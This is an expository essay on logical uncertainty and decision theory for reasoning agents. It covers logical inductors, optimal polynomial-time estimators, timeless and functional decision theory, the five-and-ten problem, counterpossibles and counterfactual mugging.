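The firm's total gains always stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If some trader could exploit the market, it could do so with some fixed budget. Its part of the firm would then make unlimited profits while the other parts lost at most $2, so the firm would eventually gain more than $1. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader can exploit the market.

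### Why a wrong price makes someone rich

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns the frequency of any suitable pseudorandom sequence. Suppose a fast program writes out the statements, the prover eventually settles each one, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. Then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p as n grows. The class of tests for pseudorandomness is slightly larger here, because a test may also use the market's prices.

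Suppose the statements that the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7 are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10. If the price kept returning to 7 cents, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the prover to settle it, and buy another the next time the price was 7 cents. The trader chooses which shares to buy by a quick calculation from the prices, so its selection rule is one of the tests in the definition of pseudorandomness. The fraction of its purchases that pay out must therefore approach 1/10.

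| Shares settled | Total cost | Expected payout | Typical variation if the payouts were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7 | $10 | $3 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $1,000 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $300 |

The trader may lose money at first, but its losses are limited because it holds only one unsettled share at a time and eventually makes about 3 cents on each. Its profits have no limit, so it would exploit the market. If the price kept returning to 13 cents, a trader could sell shares instead. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents.

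The same argument works if every statement in the sequence is a theorem, since the sequence then has frequency 1. The agent becomes nearly certain of the nth theorem by day n, even if the prover does not prove it until much later.

Traders also make the agent respect connections between statements. At any position, exactly one of the digits of π and 10 − π is odd. If the agent prices a share in each digit being odd at 45 cents, a trader can buy both shares for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1, without computing either digit. Nobody has to program the connection into the agent, as long as some fast trader exploits it.

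A troll like Demski's, who pushes a probability up and down for ever by choosing which theorems to prove, would also let a trader make unlimited money. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time. The price of every statement must therefore converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a sequence that an agent should treat as random even though it fails the definition. It consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. The statements in a block are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that cannot compute the digits should assign each statement a probability of about 1/2. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so the share of true statements so far never settles at 1/2: it is at least 90% after every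 true block and at most 10% after every false one.

The solution to this problem is to use only patient tests. A patient test picks a limited number of statements and picks no more until there has been time to settle them. It cannot give a long block much more weight than a short one. If the remote digits are hard to predict, the sequence passes all these tests with frequency 1/2, and the market price approaches 50 cents.

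### What the guarantees leave out

The algorithm is far too slow to use, because it finds its prices by trying one set after another and must eventually consider every polynomial-time trader. Garrabrant and colleagues intended it as a theoretical ideal. In 2016 they suggested that a version with a small collection of very fast traders and approximate prices might work in a limited field, but they had not tried it.

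The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the agent would still be a logical inductor as long as its prices on the other days were unchanged. So the criterion doesn't require the agent to price the googolth digit of π sensibly on any particular day.

The trader that corrects the price of 7 cents shows how long the long run can be. Suppose the prover takes about N days to settle the digit at position N. On day 1, the trader buys a share about the digit at position 10, which pays out on day 10. It then buys a share about the digit at position 10¹⁰ and has to wait ten billion days. Its third bet takes a number of days that has ten billion digits. A more efficient trader might exist, but the proof does not depend on one.

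No program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence, how long the agent will take to reach that level for good. Such a program would make it possible to tell theorems from all other statements, which no program can do in general. The agent's probability for a statement that is not a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of the deadlines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of useful estimates of computing time as a gap in the theory, along with the lack of upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do.

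The agent is also safe only from traders that lack the time to work out what it will do. *Logical Induction*'s prices come from a program, so a trader with enough computing time could run that program and see tomorrow's prices. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes a "countertrader" of this kind, which may depend on the market's program and gains at every step.

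Conditional probabilities can be very inaccurate when the condition is unlikely. The agent calculates the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. Suppose these prices should be 0.1 cents and 0.2 cents, which gives 50%. If the price of "A and B" is wrong by only 0.1 cents, the answer becomes 0% or 100%. The theorems ensure that errors in the prices shrink over time, but the errors can still be large compared with a price close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that has not yet learned how "and" works and might, on day 17, price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The conditional probability would be 1,200% if they had not capped it at 100%.

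Conditioning works well when B is consistent with the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices then form a logical inductor for the axioms with B added. But if the prover is going to refute B, B's price falls to zero and the conditional prices have no useful guarantee. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would be non-modular. A logical inductor might give similar answers before it receives the proof, but nobody had shown that it must.

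### Good answers on average

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) began with an agent that has to answer questions drawn at random from a known distribution, where a good method does well on average. This task is simpler than assigning a probability to every mathematical statement.

Kosoy's example is a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. A friend who has not worked out the answer offers odds of 10 to 1 against it. Someone who can check only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 might use the usual estimate for primes to get a probability of about 22%. A $1 bet would then have an expected gain of 0.22 × $10 − 0.78 × $1 = $1.42, so it is worth taking. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses.

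To score a method, Kosoy takes the difference between its probability and the right answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and squares it. Suppose the answer to a tenth of the questions is yes and no fast program can tell which. A method that always gives 0.1 has an average squared error of

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Always giving 0 would raise the average error to 0.1, and always giving 1/2 would raise it to 0.25. A polynomial-time method is optimal if no other polynomial-time method has a lower average error, apart from a difference that becomes negligible as the questions get larger.

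An optimal estimator can be certain. Computers can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator for larger and larger licence plates would give the right answers. Kosoy's example of a case where uncertainty remains uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. With such a function, one can construct a question about a single bit of the input that no fast program, given only the output, can answer noticeably better than by guessing. The optimal estimate is then 1/2. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography depends on them.

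Kosoy proves that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions, questions with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 have the answer yes about 60% to 70% of the time. If two events cannot both happen, adding their estimates gives an estimate for either happening. Multiplying the estimates for two events gives an estimate for both happening if learning about one gives a fast program no useful information about the other. Dividing the estimate for both events by the estimate for one gives an estimate for the other conditional on it, but only if the condition is not too rare.

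An optimal estimator always exists, in a slightly weaker sense, if the program may use a short hint for each size of question. The hint can name the best short program. An agent that cannot find the hint can do without it if another fast program can produce typical questions together with answers that are right on average. The agent can then try every short program on a sample of these solved questions and use the one with the smallest error. With a one-way function, for example, a program can easily pick an input first and then compute the output, which gives a question with a known answer.

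The agent still has to choose a distribution, so the reference-class problem remains. The number 7614829 could be a random licence plate, a random seven-digit number or a random product of two primes, and the best estimate would differ in each case. Kosoy also avoids statements such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody can say in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on one. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to such statements without needing a distribution, but there is no guarantee about its average error on questions of a particular size.

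### Promises instead of prices

Logical induction is still a standard reference on this subject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which introduces open problems to mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But a logical inductor only assigns probabilities and does not make decisions.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, proposes a standard for agents that face an endless series of decisions. The agent can consult many hypotheses, each a fast program that recommends an option and predicts its reward. Roughly, the agent must test every hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations earn them.

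Suppose the agent can take either $8 or a ticket that pays $100 if some remote digit of π is a 7. A faster computer settles the ticket afterwards, and the next decision uses a different digit. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, but one promises an average of $50 and the other promises $10. If the digits are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the agent's tickets will pay about $10 on average. The agent will stop relying on the first hypothesis and follow the second, because $10 is more than $8. It can test the first hypothesis more and more rarely, so testing costs almost nothing on average.

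The agent learns to buy the tickets without assigning a probability to any digit. An agent with limited computing power can meet this standard, but the standard concerns an endless series of decisions, so it does not determine what the agent should do in any single decision.

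## Choosing when the outputs of computations are unknown

To make a decision, an agent has to combine its beliefs about the outputs of computations with its beliefs about the physical world. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses two calculators to show why this is difficult. One is in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, and both will display the product of 678 and 987 at the same moment. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and trusts them to work, but has not done the multiplication. Someone reliable has told the observer that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. The observer gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and is certain that the two displays will match.

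### A node for the answer

A causal diagram has a node for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, one node stands for the factory that made the calculators, two for the states of the machines and two for their displays. The usual rule for reading the diagram is that if neither of two events affects the other, an observer who knows the direct causes of both learns nothing more about one from observing the other. The rule works for dice, since someone who knew exactly how two people had thrown their dice would learn nothing more about one die from hearing how the other landed.

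The rule fails for the calculators. The observer knows the full state of both machines, so the rule treats their displays as independent. It then assigns a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669186 and the one on Neptune showing 669168, although the observer knows that this cannot happen.

Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the computation's output, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who sees one display can infer the output, and from that what the other display shows.

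| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical causes only | With a node for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Leaving out this node can cost money. Yudkowsky describes a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. The displays match, so the ticket can never pay, but someone who relied on physical causes alone would value it at 1/4 × $100 = $25. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. It always pays, because the answer is one of those two numbers and both displays show it. The same person would value it at only 3/4 × $2.10, or about $1.58, and would turn down a certain profit of 10 cents.

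The node also helps with unreliable machines. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a shorter account of the same theory, three calculators compute 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Suppose these are the only candidates, they start out equally likely, and each calculator independently has a 1% chance of showing the wrong one. The odds in favour of 56,088 are then (0.99² × 0.01) to (0.01² × 0.99), or 99 to 1. An observer can use the displays as evidence about the output, just as a doctor uses symptoms as evidence about a disease.

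Yudkowsky includes the node because the observer's uncertainty about a product behaves like uncertainty about a hidden common cause, not because he thinks numbers physically affect machines. He describes uncertainty about physical states as spread over possible worlds, and uncertainty about the outputs of computations as spread over impossible possible worlds. He doesn't say how to find the probabilities for an output, and suggests that "ask a human mathematician" will do for the moment.

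Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies with two gambles. In one, they are shot if the product is 669186. In the other, they are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication would choose the first, because it gives them a 1/2 chance of dying and the second gives them a 15/16 chance. The product is 669186, so the first gamble is fatal, but it was still the better choice for someone who didn't know that.

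### When the unknown output is the agent's own decision

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which an agent's decision is itself one of the unknown outputs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

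Decision theorists disagree about what to do. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. The contents of box B are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so the theory recommends doing so.

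In Yudkowsky's version, the agent is a program called Andy. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy, run the copy through the whole experiment, and fill box B only if the copy takes just that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Like the two calculators, the two Andys run the same computation and will give the same answer, even though neither affects the other.

Yudkowsky then imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. Whenever Bob sees a player take only box B, he correctly predicts that it is full. But when his own turn comes, he treats his choice as independent of his copy's, so he imagines taking one box while his copy takes both. This is like imagining that the same calculation has different answers in Mongolia and on Neptune. Yudkowsky's rule is that Bob's model should never contain a "visible logical inconsistency". Before Andrew Wiles proved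 Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could reasonably consider a world where it was false, because nobody could see a contradiction in it. Bob can already see the contradiction in a world where one computation has two outputs.

Bob's mistake can cost him money even if he is determined to take both boxes. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button lets him take both boxes and bet $100 that box B is full. The bet pays $500 if he wins. If he treats his choice as independent of the contents, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But his copy presses the same button, so the experimenters leave box B empty, and he goes home with $900.

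Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposes instead, includes a node for the output of the agent's own decision procedure:

1. The agent sets this node to one of its options.
2. It follows the arrows to everything that depends on the output, including its own action and those of any copies.
3. It works out the expected utility of the result.
4. It does the same for every other option and takes the best.

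If Andy sets the node to "only box B", the copy takes only box B, the experimenters fill it, and Andy gets $1 million. If he sets it to "both boxes", he gets $1,000. He therefore takes only box B.

A predictor does not have to run an exact copy of Andy. Yudkowsky compares this to the story of the young Gauss, who found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the prediction is right 999 times in 1,000, the diagram can include an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction, labelled with that probability. The expected payoff is then 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000 for taking only box B and $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $2,000 for taking both.

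The theory does not treat every correlation as something the agent can control. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of a throat infection before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't, because a gene makes people both like gum and catch the infection. Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among those with it, 89% of people who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among those without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Taken at face value, evidential decision theory recommends avoiding gum, because chewing is evidence that one has the gene. A timeless agent's decision procedure does not affect whether it has the gene. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of having the gene, chewing reduces its risk of death from 55% to 48.5%, so it chews.

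A deterministic program can give only one output in a given situation, so all but one of the options it considers are logically impossible, even when it is choosing between tea and coffee. Yudkowsky accepts that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds too, but it does not know which are impossible until it has decided.

The agent also has to suppose an output without treating it as an observation. If Andy saw his copy take both boxes, he could infer that this option had scored higher in their shared calculation. If he drew the same kind of inference from merely supposing he would choose an option, each option would seem best as soon as he considered it.

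### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories avoid these difficulties by treating the agent as cleanly separated from its environment and able to act on it from outside. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about may be able to prove things about its own behaviour, and some of these proofs can mislead it.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the agent can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It compares this with "if I take the $5, I get $5", concludes that the $5 is better, and takes it. Its proof was therefore correct, even though the choice is obviously bad.

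This can happen even if nobody gives the agent a proof about what it will do. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose the agent's program searches for a proof of S, takes the $5 if it finds one and otherwise takes the $10. This seems sensible because S makes the $5 look better. If the agent proves S, it will take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S will be true. The second half will also be true, because it only concerns what happens if the agent takes the $10, which it won't. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove all this, so they prove that if S is provable, it is true. According to Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this about a sentence also prove the sentence. S is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

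Using probabilities instead of proofs does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that in a complete description of a deterministic world, any action the agent will not take has probability 0. Evidential decision theory requires the probability of each outcome given each action, and calculating this for an action with probability 0 means dividing by zero.

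A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may still be wrong. In an example from the same paper, an agent is almost sure to take a poor option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Suppose the options are $5 and $10, and repairs cost $8. The agent expects to end up with $2 given that it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. But the damage comes from the cosmic rays, so deliberately taking the $10 would not cause it.

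### Keeping every option possible

Fallenstein's 2012 proposal, which gave equal weights to the worlds that the agent's theorems had not yet deleted, also included a procedure for making decisions. The agent chooses a policy, which specifies what it would do after each thing it might observe:

1. It lists every available policy.
2. It "plays chicken with the universe". If any policy has a probability of 0, it immediately follows that policy.
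3. Otherwise, for each policy, it calculates its expected utility in the remaining worlds where it follows that policy.
4. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility. If there is a tie, it uses the one that comes first alphabetically.

The agent never has to carry out the threat in the second step. Suppose it followed a policy with probability 0. The sentence saying that the agent follows this policy would then be true, so the world that marks every sentence correctly would mark it true. That world always has some weight, so the policy's probability would be above 0, which is a contradiction. Every policy therefore has a positive probability, and the third step never divides by zero.

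The agent still needs to have proved something useful about its situation. Suppose it considers only two sentences, "I take the $10" and "I get $10", and gets $5 if the second is false. There are four worlds, one for each combination of true and false. Before the agent proves anything, it expects $7.50 from either note and breaks the tie alphabetically. If it then proves that it gets $10 exactly when it takes the $10 note, only two worlds remain. It now expects $10 from the $10 note and $5 from the other, so it takes the $10. It cannot also have proved that it would take the $5. If it had, the second step would have made it take the $10, and it would have proved something false from true axioms.

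This works only if the agent decides before it has proved too much. Fallenstein noted that the axioms are strong enough that one can simulate the agent in them and prove what it does. If someone kept generating theorems after the agent stops, the probability of every policy except the actual one would eventually fall to 0.

Giving an action a positive probability also does not guarantee sensible expectations about it. In the cosmic-ray example, the $10 option has a positive probability, but only from cases where the agent is damaged, and playing chicken would not change that.

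Kosoy proposed giving each option a larger chance. Kosoy's optimal estimators, which are fast programs with the smallest average squared error, can estimate what happens when an agent takes a particular action. *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* gives a condition under which any two of these estimators agree even about cases where the agent does not take that action. The condition fails if the estimators can predict the agent too well, so Kosoy has the agent choose by a lottery that depends on pretended randomness.

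Suppose the agent wants to choose among three options with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. With truly random numbers between 0 and 1, it could draw one number and take the first option if that number was at most 0.2. Otherwise, it could draw another and take the second option if the new number was at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the third if not. Kosoy's agent does the same with numbers from a fixed function that no fast program can predict. The agent remains deterministic, but an estimator cannot rule out any of its options.

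Kosoy proved that if each of n options has a probability of at least ζ, the lowest eigenvalue of the estimator's matrix of predictions is at least about ζⁿ/(n(n + 1)). In the simplest case, this eigenvalue is the estimated probability of the least likely option. With two options that each have a probability of at least 10%, the bound is only about 0.17%, but any fixed bound above zero is enough to keep the estimates stable. Kosoy also proved that a function with truly random values would be unpredictable enough with probability 1, but this result does not identify a function that an agent could compute.

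With the lottery, an agent that takes the $5 once in every hundred choices loses an average of 5 cents per choice. A commenter thought Kosoy's method was essentially the same as playing chicken, and Kosoy agreed that it was more or less a formal version of the commenter's earlier proposal.

Random choices can also mislead an agent in Newcomb's problem. *Predictable Exploration* points out that the agent learns from them what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes but takes only box B in one game out of a hundred, chosen in a way the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor leaves box B empty every time, so the agent gets nothing in that game and $1,000 in the others. It will conclude that taking only box B is a mistake, although an agent that always did so would get $1 million.

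The agent could instead experiment on a schedule that the predictor knows. But if the agent can predict the schedule too, it knows which action it will take in each game and again assigns the other action a probability close to 0. Kosoy planned to deal with predictors by having the agent choose a policy instead of a single action.

### What follows from an impossible supposition?

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. For example, "If 678 × 987 were 669168, the calculator on Neptune would show 669168" seems true, while "If 678 × 987 were 669168, Neptune would explode" seems false. Ordinary logic does not distinguish between them, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a more serious example. If P were equal to NP, much of the internet's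 cryptography would fail, and this would seem true even if someone proved that P and NP are different.

Functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, depends on conditionals like these. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it in 2018, and Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended it in 2020. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defines it by comparing it with causal decision theory. Both theories calculate the expected utility of an option a as

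the sum, over all states s, of P(s, supposing X) × V(a, s),

where V(a, s) is the value of choosing a in state s. In causal decision theory, X is "the agent chooses a". In functional decision theory, X is "the agent's decision algorithm ranks a highest". An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so X is impossible for every option except the one that the algorithm actually ranks highest.

Critics object to some of functional decision theory's recommendations. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see $1 million in box B, the theory still recommends leaving the $1,000 in box A. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result, and they call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles "the main drawback" of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

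Soares and Fallenstein had already tried to develop such a theory in two ways. They illustrate both with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a program treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own and assigns probability p to the opponent cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects. But identical programs must make the same choice, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each.

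The first attempt uses a diagram like Yudkowsky's, in which a single node for the shared algorithm determines both choices. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives each program 2 and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so both cooperate. The node can also represent an imperfect copy. If the opponent makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

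Somebody still has to draw the diagram, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to recognise that two programs run the same algorithm, especially if one is in a different programming language or its author has disguised how it works. They also did not know how a change to one algorithm's output should affect others that are correlated with it but never refer to it. Yudkowsky had similar doubts about using causal diagrams for mathematics. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then anyone who knows A can be certain of D. Causes usually don't guarantee their effects, so learning about an intermediate event often helps predict the end of a causal chain, even for someone who knows how it began.

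In the second attempt, which needs no diagram, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that one of its actions implies each outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action gives 3, then proves that cooperating gives 2, so it cooperates. The proof automatically accounts for any copies of the agent because it uses a complete description of the world and of the agent's program.

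Proof search can go wrong when someone uses it to evaluate a different agent. Suppose that an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which give 3, 2 and 1, and that its program always chooses Low. The axioms prove that it does not choose Med, so they also prove "if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3", the same kind of spurious implication as in the five-and-ten problem. If the search checks Med before High, it will wrongly identify Med as the best action.

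An agent that uses this search to make its own decisions avoids the mistake. If it could prove that it would not choose some action a, it could also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The search would then stop at the top of the list, either at a or at another action that also seems to lead there. It can't stop at a, because the axioms would then have proved something false. If it stops at another action, that action really leads to the best outcome, because otherwise the agent could also have proved that it would not choose it, which is impossible for the action it does choose. So the agent either gets the best outcome or cannot prove that it will avoid any particular action, and in the second case there are no false implications of this kind.

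The method also requires a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no program can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein wanted only to define the best action, though, and did not expect anyone to run the search. The method also fails when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent using the method will do. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a better theory of logical uncertainty might help, but were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

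Even perfectly accurate probabilities would not be enough to identify the right counterpossibles. Suppose an agent correctly guesses that a remote digit of π is even. If it had guessed "odd", it would presumably have been wrong, because the digit would still have been even. But if we instead hold fixed that the guess matches the digit, then the digit would have been odd. Probabilities for every combination of guess and digit do not determine which fact to hold fixed. For a coin toss, we can decide using a causal model, in which the guess does not affect how the coin lands, but there is no accepted equivalent for logical facts.

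Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, thinks that functional decision theory can often avoid counterpossibles. "My decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm the agent uses, and the agent might have used a different one. Similarly, someone who does not know what one of the calculators is computing can imagine it showing 669168, because it would if someone had set it to compute 432 × 1,549. Most people do not know what algorithm they use to make decisions, so they can consider making a different choice without supposing anything impossible.

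This does not help an agent that knows its own source code and is certain it would run the same program whatever it decided. Soares and Fallenstein had artificial agents like this in mind. Kocurek looks for a way for such agents to use counterpossibles safely.

In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised the concern that impossible suppositions might violate the probability axioms. If an agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, each should have a probability of 1, but the axioms require P(not-A) = 1 − P(A) = 0. Kocurek replies that the agent and the theorist may mean different things by "not". The agent can accept both the sentence A and the sentence "not A", while the theorist's probability that the agent's world fails to contain A is still 0. The weights of Fallenstein's worlds likewise add up to 1 whatever sentences those worlds contain.

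The other concern is how an agent can know which counterpossibles are true. Researchers can often discover causes by experiment, but nobody can run an experiment in which 678 × 987 has a different value. Kocurek suggests that supposing something impossible means considering a different interpretation of the words. The agent would look for an interpretation that makes the "if" part true and check whether the "then" part is also true under that interpretation.

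This resembles Cresswell's view that words such as "and" change their meanings in an impossible world. Jago objected that such worlds do not explain ignorance, but the objection does not apply directly to Kocurek, who is explaining how to reason from a supposition. The agent must still decide how much to reinterpret. If it supposes that its own algorithm has a different output, should it suppose the same about an opponent's program that is equivalent but looks different? Kocurek says the answer depends on context and that, in a sense, the problem remains. An agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma would need to settle this before using the method, as it would before using Soares and Fallenstein's diagram.

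### Betting on the laws of nature

Causal decision theorists have also used impossible worlds in problems without predictors or copies. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A scientist finishing a paper must either endorse or deny L, a proposed set of deterministic laws of physics. The scientist is 99% sure that L is true. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, so the scientist should obviously endorse L.

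Causal decision theory seems to permit denying L, because of a standard account by David Lewis of what would happen if someone acted differently. On this account, we consider a world with the same past as ours, in which a small miracle makes the person act differently. If L is true and the scientist endorses it, then L and the past together made the endorsement inevitable. The nearest world where the scientist denies L has the same past, so L must be false there and the denial is correct. Similarly, if L is true and the scientist denies it, endorsing it would have been wrong.

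| What actually happens | Endorsing would win (Lewis) | Denying would win (Lewis) | Endorsing would win (laws fixed) | Denying would win (laws fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist endorses L, L is true | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scientist endorses L, L is false | no | yes or no | no | yes |
| Scientist denies L, L is true | no | no | yes | no |
| Scientist denies L, L is false | yes or no | yes | no | yes |

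Lewis's account implies that denying L would win whenever endorsing it would. For someone who is sure they will endorse L, endorsing it has an expected value of 0.99 and denying it has an expected value of at least 0.99, so causal decision theory permits denying it. If the laws are instead held fixed, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

Williamson and Sandgren keep the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, following a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Nolan. The nearest world where the scientist denies L has the same laws and past as ours. Together, these imply that the scientist endorses L, but the scientist denies it. This world is contradictory, but the contradiction does not make every statement true there.

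To keep impossibility from spreading, Williamson and Sandgren add a rule that worlds with more impossible facts are, other things being equal, further from ours. In Nolan's example, a world just like ours except that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close, while a world where every statement is true is very distant. Without this rule, the nearest world where the scientist does not endorse L might be one where the scientist both endorses it and doesn't. The scientist would then win by endorsing L in that world, so not endorsing it would seem to do no harm. The rule also suggests an answer to the bet on a digit of π that seemed to be worth half a billion dollars. The agent should ignore worlds where the digit has the wrong parity and the agent also wins $1 billion for no reason, because the win adds an extra impossibility.

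Some philosophers avoid impossible worlds by keeping the laws fixed and letting the distant past vary. On their view, if the scientist had acted differently, the early universe would have been slightly different. Williamson and Sandgren object that this only moves the problem to bets about the past. If the scientist is sure that physics is deterministic and is betting on whether the universe was once in a particular state, the same argument permits betting against that state, however strong the evidence for it.

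Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution for readers who do not accept impossible worlds. The scientist can bet on whether L is true in the actual world, which does not depend on what is true in other worlds. But the claim that L is true in the actual world, like a claim about a digit of π, is true in every possible world or in none, so a theory that gives probabilities only to sets of possible worlds has to give it probability 1 or 0. They conclude that anyone who uses this solution needs a theory of probability that can give such claims values between 0 and 1.

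Someone who uses impossible worlds can still favor taking both of Newcomb's boxes. In Andy's case, keeping the past fixed means keeping the copy's choice fixed. If the copy took both boxes, then in the nearest world where Andy takes only box B, the copy still took both and box B is empty. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky excludes that world because the same computation has two different outputs in it. Instead, he keeps the match between the two Andys fixed and lets the copy's past choice vary with Andy's decision.

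## Whether to act on worlds since shown to be impossible

Someone who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem expects to find $1 million in it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which an agent can pay for a reward that it already knows it will not receive. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and on heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about this after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

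| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. After the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that is best according to its prior, even after learning how the coin landed. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which recommends paying, a few months after Nesov's essay.

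One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. If Omega then said that it would have handed over $10,000 but had predicted a refusal, the reader argued, anyone would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another reader replied that the coin had already landed, so the chances were no longer even.

A third reader imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better if p is below about 33%. Others replied that someone standing in front of Omega has good evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. But an updateless agent chooses its policy by its prior, so it should use the probability it gave to meeting No-mega before it met either predictor.

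### A digit of π in place of the coin

Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a logical coin, a hard-to-compute logical fact. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay when the digit was even. An agent that sees a coin land tails can still think it might have landed heads, but one that has computed the digit knows that an odd digit is impossible. Nesov wanted to show that this difference should not affect the decision.

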